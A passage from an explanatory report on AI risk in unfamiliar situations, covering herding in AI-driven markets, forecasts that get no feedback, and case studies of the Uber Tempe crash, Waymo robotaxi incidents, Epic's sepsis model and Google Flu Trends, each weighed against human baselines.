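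But the same reasoning implies that AI would calm markets most of the time. When a shock is small, the models will all stay in the market, and their buying will absorb it. Danielsson and Uthemann write that AI "lowers volatility and fattens tails", meaning that small swings become smaller and extreme ones more likely. If they are right, a long quiet period after banks adopt AI is not evidence that the system has become safer.

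One proposal is for central banks to commit in advance to lend automatically once markets fall by a set amount. AI models that factor in this lending would be less likely to join a run. Switching the models off in a crisis would be harder because, as Danielsson (2025) points out in *AI and financial stability*, banks may by then depend on them to function.

### How strong the financial evidence is

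Nobody has yet observed a crisis of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning and simulations. Cecchetti and colleagues list 11 existing features of AI that could add to systemic risk, including the uniformity of models, excessive trust, speed, and poor handling of events with little precedent, which they call being "history-constrained". They identify which features could worsen which weaknesses of the financial system, but don't estimate by how much.

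They also give reasons to be cautious about the list. Uniformity existed before AI, because risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems. Sudden crashes caused by fast trading programs have so far done limited damage, and prices soon recovered. AI may also help supervisors explore scenarios that have never happened. Some economists go further and expect AI to make markets more efficient, because machines process information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this argument holds only if markets are perfect.

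Experiments with language models as traders give mixed results. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that in Federal Reserve experiments, AI agents followed the herd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their instructions. Simulations with up to 1,000 agents have produced bubbles much like those in real markets. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, and that they sold winning investments too early and kept losing ones too long (the disposition effect). Nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

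The Federal Reserve result on herding is encouraging, but it doesn't address Danielsson's main worry, which is that banks will sell together even without copying each other if they use the same model and receive the same news. *Machine Spirits* (2026) suggests that AI traders may have looked stabilising in earlier experiments only because they were so alike. If so, a mixture of different models that adapt to one another could be less stable, whereas Danielsson expects variety to help. Both could be right if differences in how traders see a shock help stability but constant attempts to outguess each other don't.

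### Advice that nobody can score

A bank finds out what its trades earned, but governments and companies also make decisions whose results are hard to judge even years later. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) is about organisations that use language models for such decisions. Many of these decisions involve deep uncertainty, in which experts don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. Nobody can then list the situations $s$ in the formula, let alone give their probabilities.

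Pilditch describes seven factors that reinforce each other. Suppose a ministry asks a language model to forecast a rival country's policy. The problem is so opaque that analysts rarely discover mistakes, so they start to trust the forecasts. The ministry stops paying for slower human forecasts, and its analysts lose the ability to check the model's output. Newer models write more convincingly, whether or not they forecast better, and other ministries adopt them to keep up. Soon many organisations are making similar decisions on problems that affect one another, so a shared error spreads.

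The argument depends mainly on the lack of feedback, which can hide a model's true accuracy for decades. Suppose the ministry makes one major forecast a year and believes the model is right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. It would usually need more than 30 forecasts, and so more than 30 years, to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

Pilditch wrote in January 2024 that there was no positive evidence that language models reasoned better than people under uncertainty. That assessment is dated, since newer models can run experiments and often identify questions that the data don't settle. Better models would make fewer errors, but the ministry would still struggle to find out how many they made. Where feedback exists, an organisation can estimate a model's error rate by testing it on many small forecasts that resolve within weeks, though success on those is weaker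 evidence about a unique event.

### The missing comparison

To call harm "more likely", we also need a baseline, which is whoever or whatever would face the same situations instead. Suppose a human courier on a cargo bicycle would otherwise do the delivery robot's rounds. The courier is sometimes distracted and misjudges 0.5% of familiar encounters, but only 5% of the kinds of encounter that are new to the robot.

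| Per million encounters | Robot | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in familiar kinds | 988 | 4,940 |
| Errors in kinds new to the robot | 2,400 | 600 |
| All errors | 3,388 | 5,540 |
| Injuries, if 1 error in 100 causes one | 34 | 55 |
| Injuries, if 1 error in 100 causes one in familiar kinds and 1 in 10 in new kinds | 250 | 109 |

The robot makes fewer errors overall than the courier, even though it is four times as likely to misjudge something new. If all errors are equally dangerous, the robot also injures fewer people, as long as new situations make up less than about 2.6% of encounters. If errors in new situations are ten times as dangerous as other errors, it injures more than twice as many people as the courier. People who agree on every error rate could therefore still disagree about whether the robot is safer, because they may disagree about how dangerous errors in new situations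 are.

The alternative to using an AI model has faults too. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. A self-driving car doesn't get drunk, distracted or tired, but it may drive worse than a person in bad weather, and some of the crashes involving alcohol would have happened with a sober driver too. The alternative may also be a simpler machine, such as a robot that stops whenever anything comes within two metres.

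Pilditch treats human performance as the key comparison for AI in decisions under deep uncertainty, and cites many experiments in which people reasoned badly, for example by seeking only evidence that supported what they already believed. An AI doesn't have to be nearly perfect to improve on that. But if people lose their skills through relying on AI, comparing it with people ten years later will make it look better than it is.

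Human financial supervisors also missed the 2008 crisis, and they had no more data on it than a model would have had. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI has no intrinsic advantage over them in preventing crises, which does not mean it would do worse. They expect more crises mainly because AI systems would act alike and very fast. Twenty banks that all used the same excellent causal model could still pull out their money at the same moment.

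## Failures on record in driving, medicine and forecasting

The invented examples of robots and couriers illustrate how risks add up, but we need real failures to test whether the argument holds in practice. A failure supports the argument if something had changed since the system was trained and knowledge of causes would have prevented the mistake. Investigators often find simpler explanations, such as a poor design decision, bad data or human inattention.

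### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's calculations in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

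| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

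The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when its sensors first detected her. Even within the limits Uber had set for ordinary braking, a car at that speed can stop in about 41 metres, the distance it travels in 2.1 seconds before braking. But each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When it kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle", it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do.

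The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response because it worried about false alarms, and it had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

The discarded history probably mattered more than the failure to allow for jaywalkers, which is how people often summarise the finding. The software didn't assign pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing, but it could still predict from their speed and direction that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

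The rules for predicting paths appear to have been Uber's design decisions, not associations a network had learned from examples. The failure could still be called a lack of causal knowledge, since giving an object a new label doesn't change how it is moving. The situation wasn't new. Test operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere, and it removed the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision.

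The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's inattention while she looked at her phone. It added that Uber had assessed the risks poorly and done too little to keep operators alert. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers there must stop for a school bus that is flashing red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses.

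Waymo explained why in a filing to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the school bus, and moved the car out of the way.

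One part of the software was now receiving different inputs from another part, which amounts to a distribution shift inside the car, even though the streets had not changed. A driver who knows why a school bus has stopped also knows that getting out of its way achieves nothing, so it is fair to describe this failure as a lack of causal knowledge. An engineer might equally call it an ordinary software fault, in which a change to one component breaks another. Police issued 12 citations, and no collisions occurred. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

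Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that the company refused a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

More incidents followed, including one in Austin on 12 January 2026, described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The person made the mistake here, after the software had detected its own uncertainty and handed over the decision, as safety engineers recommend.

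In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The fix therefore didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. The update was finished eight weeks after the first known incident, and the following year had about 36 weeks of school. If NHTSA's count covers that whole year, most incidents would fall after the fix even if it had cut the weekly number by three-quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

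### Power cuts, floods and roadworks

In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo described what happened in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked at once that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

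Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15. If a power cut doubles the requests to 30 a minute, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait another half hour.

Waymo's software could handle a dark traffic signal, but it had not faced so many at once. The weak point was a confirmation rule that Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to resolve if a company treats each car as independent.

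The flooding case looks more like a gap in knowledge. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A system with no model of what deep water does to a car could behave like this, but so could one whose threshold for stopping was set too high. Waymo gave no cause in the filing. Its first remedy was to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This lowers $P(s)$ in the formula for harm but doesn't change the chance of an error in a flood.

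Waymo also had trouble with roadworks on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. Roadworks are a familiar kind of situation, so poor recognition and badly set priorities explain these events better than novelty does. Seven cars making the same mistake on one day also shows how errors can coincide when vehicles share software.

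SFist's *Report as Waymo works to solve problems it creates new ones in* (2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents, based on police reports, lawsuits, city complaints and videos. In one, a passenger escaped through a window after a car drove into floodwater. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that a car blocked an ambulance. Waymo told CNN that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. These accounts don't show what the software calculated, so it is unclear whether the cars lacked a causal model or a rule about ambulances.

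### Crashes compared with human drivers

The same cars crash far less often than human drivers do. Waymo's published comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

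| Comparison | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Teoh and colleagues | Bad enough that a person would report it to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Teoh and colleagues | The same, with a non-fatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

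Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to NHTSA and takes the human rates from police records in the same counties. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so most of the gap does not depend on the assumption.

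Teoh and colleagues handled the reporting problem differently, by reading descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated vehicles and counting only those they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. These made up 22% of the total and included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars. This method requires judgement, but not an estimate of how many crashes people conceal. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) breaks the result down by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

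Both comparisons leave out freeways, so they provide little evidence about the construction-zone failures. They also include no driving in real snow, and neither adjusts for the time of day. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they are suitable for measuring the effect on today's roads but don't show how the cars compare with a careful driver. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo accepts that its cars have driven too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had only about three fatalities over the same distance.

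Crash counts also miss some of the harm. They leave out cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and cars that delay an ambulance on its way to a patient. Still, Waymo's figures imply about 840 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Rare failures would have to cause uncounted harm on a similar scale to cancel that benefit. The incidents on record are far less harmful than that, although nobody has measured the harm from ambulance delays.

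### How people handle the same situations

Like the delivery robot, Waymo's cars could be safer than people on average but worse in rare situations. Showing that they are worse requires data on how people handle those situations, and such data are scarce. The Austin incident of 12 January is the clearest direct comparison, because the NTSB has video of a robotaxi and human drivers encountering the same bus. Five human drivers passed the bus illegally, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped.

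This case involves only one bus, and human drivers often break the same rule. In a 2024 survey by the US association of state directors of school transport, about 98,000 bus drivers counted about 66,000 illegal passes in one day, or about two for every three buses. Comparing human drivers with Waymo would require knowing what share of each group's vehicles passed a stopped bus when they met one. Neither the survey nor Waymo's filing gives that share.

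People drive into floods too. According to the US National Weather Service, more than half of flood drownings happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Again, nobody has counted how many drivers reach a flooded road and turn back.

Waymo has tried to fill the gap with simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These situations are severe and unusual, so the result is evidence that the software can handle more than routine driving. But human crashes come from situations that people found difficult, so the test leaves out those that people manage easily and software doesn't, such as making way for an ambulance.

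The power cut is the best evidence that robotaxis can do worse than people, because a human driver at a dark signal can go without waiting for company staff to confirm that it is safe. But police also had to direct human drivers at some junctions.

### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Medicine is a better test of the argument because some of its prediction models learn directly from patients' records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* describes it as a form of logistic regression that Epic developed and tested on 405,000 patient encounters. Such models are easy to read, but hospitals could not read this one because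 Epic treated it as proprietary.

Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at a commonly used threshold the model missed 1,709 of those cases. It raised alarms in 6,971 stays, but patients had sepsis in only about 12% of them.

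Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to doctors. This is a problem with the data and the target, so a causal model trained to predict the same codes would have had it too.

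Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later found a problem more directly related to prediction without causal understanding. They tested the model on about 77,000 patients at Michigan and varied which of its predictions counted in the evaluation.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| Throughout the hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

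Doctors order blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection. The pattern suggests that the model depended largely on signs that doctors were already suspicious, such as tests and treatments they had ordered. These signs were a shortcut, like the markers on the chest X-rays. An alarm based on them can score well without giving doctors new information. Drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from the doctor's suspicion to the tests, would have exposed the problem, as would checking when the alarms came.

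The COVID-19 pandemic then exposed the model to a disease that hadn't existed when Epic built it. In another study, Wong and colleagues found that across 24 hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alarm each day rose from 9% to 21% as the pandemic arrived. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020. Some of the alarms may have been correct, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but the hospital could no longer assume that an alarm meant what it had before the pandemic.

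Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It adopted a more standard definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the faults that the Michigan researchers found. The Michigan studies measured only the model's predictions, so they don't show how many patients it harmed or helped.

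In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues worked with doctors to create artificial patients whose condition was critical or rapidly getting worse. Models that predict deaths in hospital failed to recognise 66% of the critical conditions. The researchers concluded that training on patient data alone leaves dangerous gaps, and that developers need to add medical knowledge. Doctors know that the body needs oxygen, so they can recognise a very low oxygen level as dangerous even if they haven't seen many such patients. The result fits premises 2 and 3 well, but the patients weren't real, and training on more extreme cases might also have closed some of the gaps.

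### Google Flu Trends

The most famous forecasting failure involved a very simple model, Google Flu Trends. Launched in 2008, it estimated how much flu there was in the United States from people's Google searches. Search data were available within about a day, while official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one or two weeks.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues described the method in 2009. They tested 50 million common search terms for how well each one tracked the CDC's figures, and combined the best 45 into a single number, $Q$, the share of all searches that used one of them. They then fitted

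$$\text{logit}(I) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{logit}(Q),$$

where $I$ is the share of visits to doctors that involve flu-like illness and $\text{logit}(p) = \ln(p/(1-p))$. On data they had held out, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The model then underestimated the first wave of swine flu in spring 2009, which came outside the normal flu season. Google revised the search terms that autumn. In the winter of 2012–13, the revised model at one point estimated about twice as much flu-like illness as the CDC reported. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

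Google's researchers attributed the winter error mainly to news coverage, which led healthy people to search for flu. Suppose 2% of people have flu, and 10% of those with flu and 0.1% of healthy people search for it. If alarming news doubles the searches by healthy people, a model that doesn't account for the news will estimate that 3% of people have flu.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, thought news coverage couldn't be the whole explanation, because the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggested two other causes. One was that Google had chosen its search terms from 50 million candidates using only 1,152 data points, so some were bound to match the flu data without being related to flu. Searches about high-school basketball, for example, matched because both peak in winter. The other was that Google kept changing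 its search engine. It began to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms, which could lead to more searches about flu. Outsiders couldn't determine how much each factor contributed, because Google never published the 45 terms it used.

All these explanations fit the argument. Flu causes searches, but so do news and the design of the search engine, and the model counted those searches as signs of flu. The basketball searches had no causal link to flu. A causal diagram would have shown Google that the relationship between searches and flu could change, but to correct the estimates, Google would also have needed to measure how much the news and the new features affected searches.

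However, the remedies that worked didn't require a causal model. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's forecasts were off by an average of 0.486 percentage points of doctor visits, compared with 0.311 for a simple projection from CDC figures that were already weeks old and 0.232 for a combination of the two. In 2015 Yang, Santillana and Kou published a method called ARGO, which also combines searches with past CDC figures and refits the model every week to the latest two years of data. It was much more accurate than Google Flu Trends. ARGO doesn't model why people search, but it can adapt because the correct figures arrive a week or two later. Correcting a sepsis alarm afterwards doesn't help a patient it has already missed.

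### Which cases support the argument

| Case | What was new | Best explanation | Recorded harm | Support for the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | News and changes to the search engine altered what people typed | An association that stopped holding | None known | Strong |
| Epic sepsis model | Use before doctors suspected sepsis, and later COVID-19 | Reliance on doctors' suspicions, and a poor definition of sepsis | Missed cases and false alarms, with unknown effects on patients | Fairly strong |
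| Models of hospital deaths (2025) | Extreme symptoms | Too few such patients in the data, and no medical knowledge | None, as the patients were artificial | Moderate |
| Waymo and school buses, before the fix | Different predictions from another part of the software | A change that broke an older rule | 12 citations | Moderate |
| Waymo in floods, roadworks and emergencies | Unusual scenes, though roadworks are common | Partly unknown, partly poor recognition and priorities | Delays, and at least one passenger in danger | Unclear |
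| Waymo in the power cut | Thousands of dark signals at once | Too few staff for the confirmation rule | Congestion | Weak |
| Uber in Tempe | Very little | Design decisions and a distracted operator | One death | Weak |
| Waymo and the Austin bus, 12 January 2026 | Nothing | A remote assistant's mistake | None | None |

The cases that best fit the argument have little or no recorded harm, and the only death is among the weakest fits. This is partly because investigators can find out more about a simple statistical model than about a robotaxi, whose maker publishes only a short account of each fault. Waymo's unexplained failures could rank higher or lower in the table if the company released more detail.

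The two strongest cases, Google's flu model and Epic's sepsis model, also involve regressions rather than neural networks. They were opaque because the companies kept the details secret for commercial reasons. Anyone could have read the models if Google had published its search terms and Epic its weights.

Investigators study failures, but usually nobody records the unfamiliar situations that a system handles well. The count of 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed is a rare exception. Without similar counts for floods, ambulances and unusual patients, nobody can calculate from these cases how often such systems fail in new situations.
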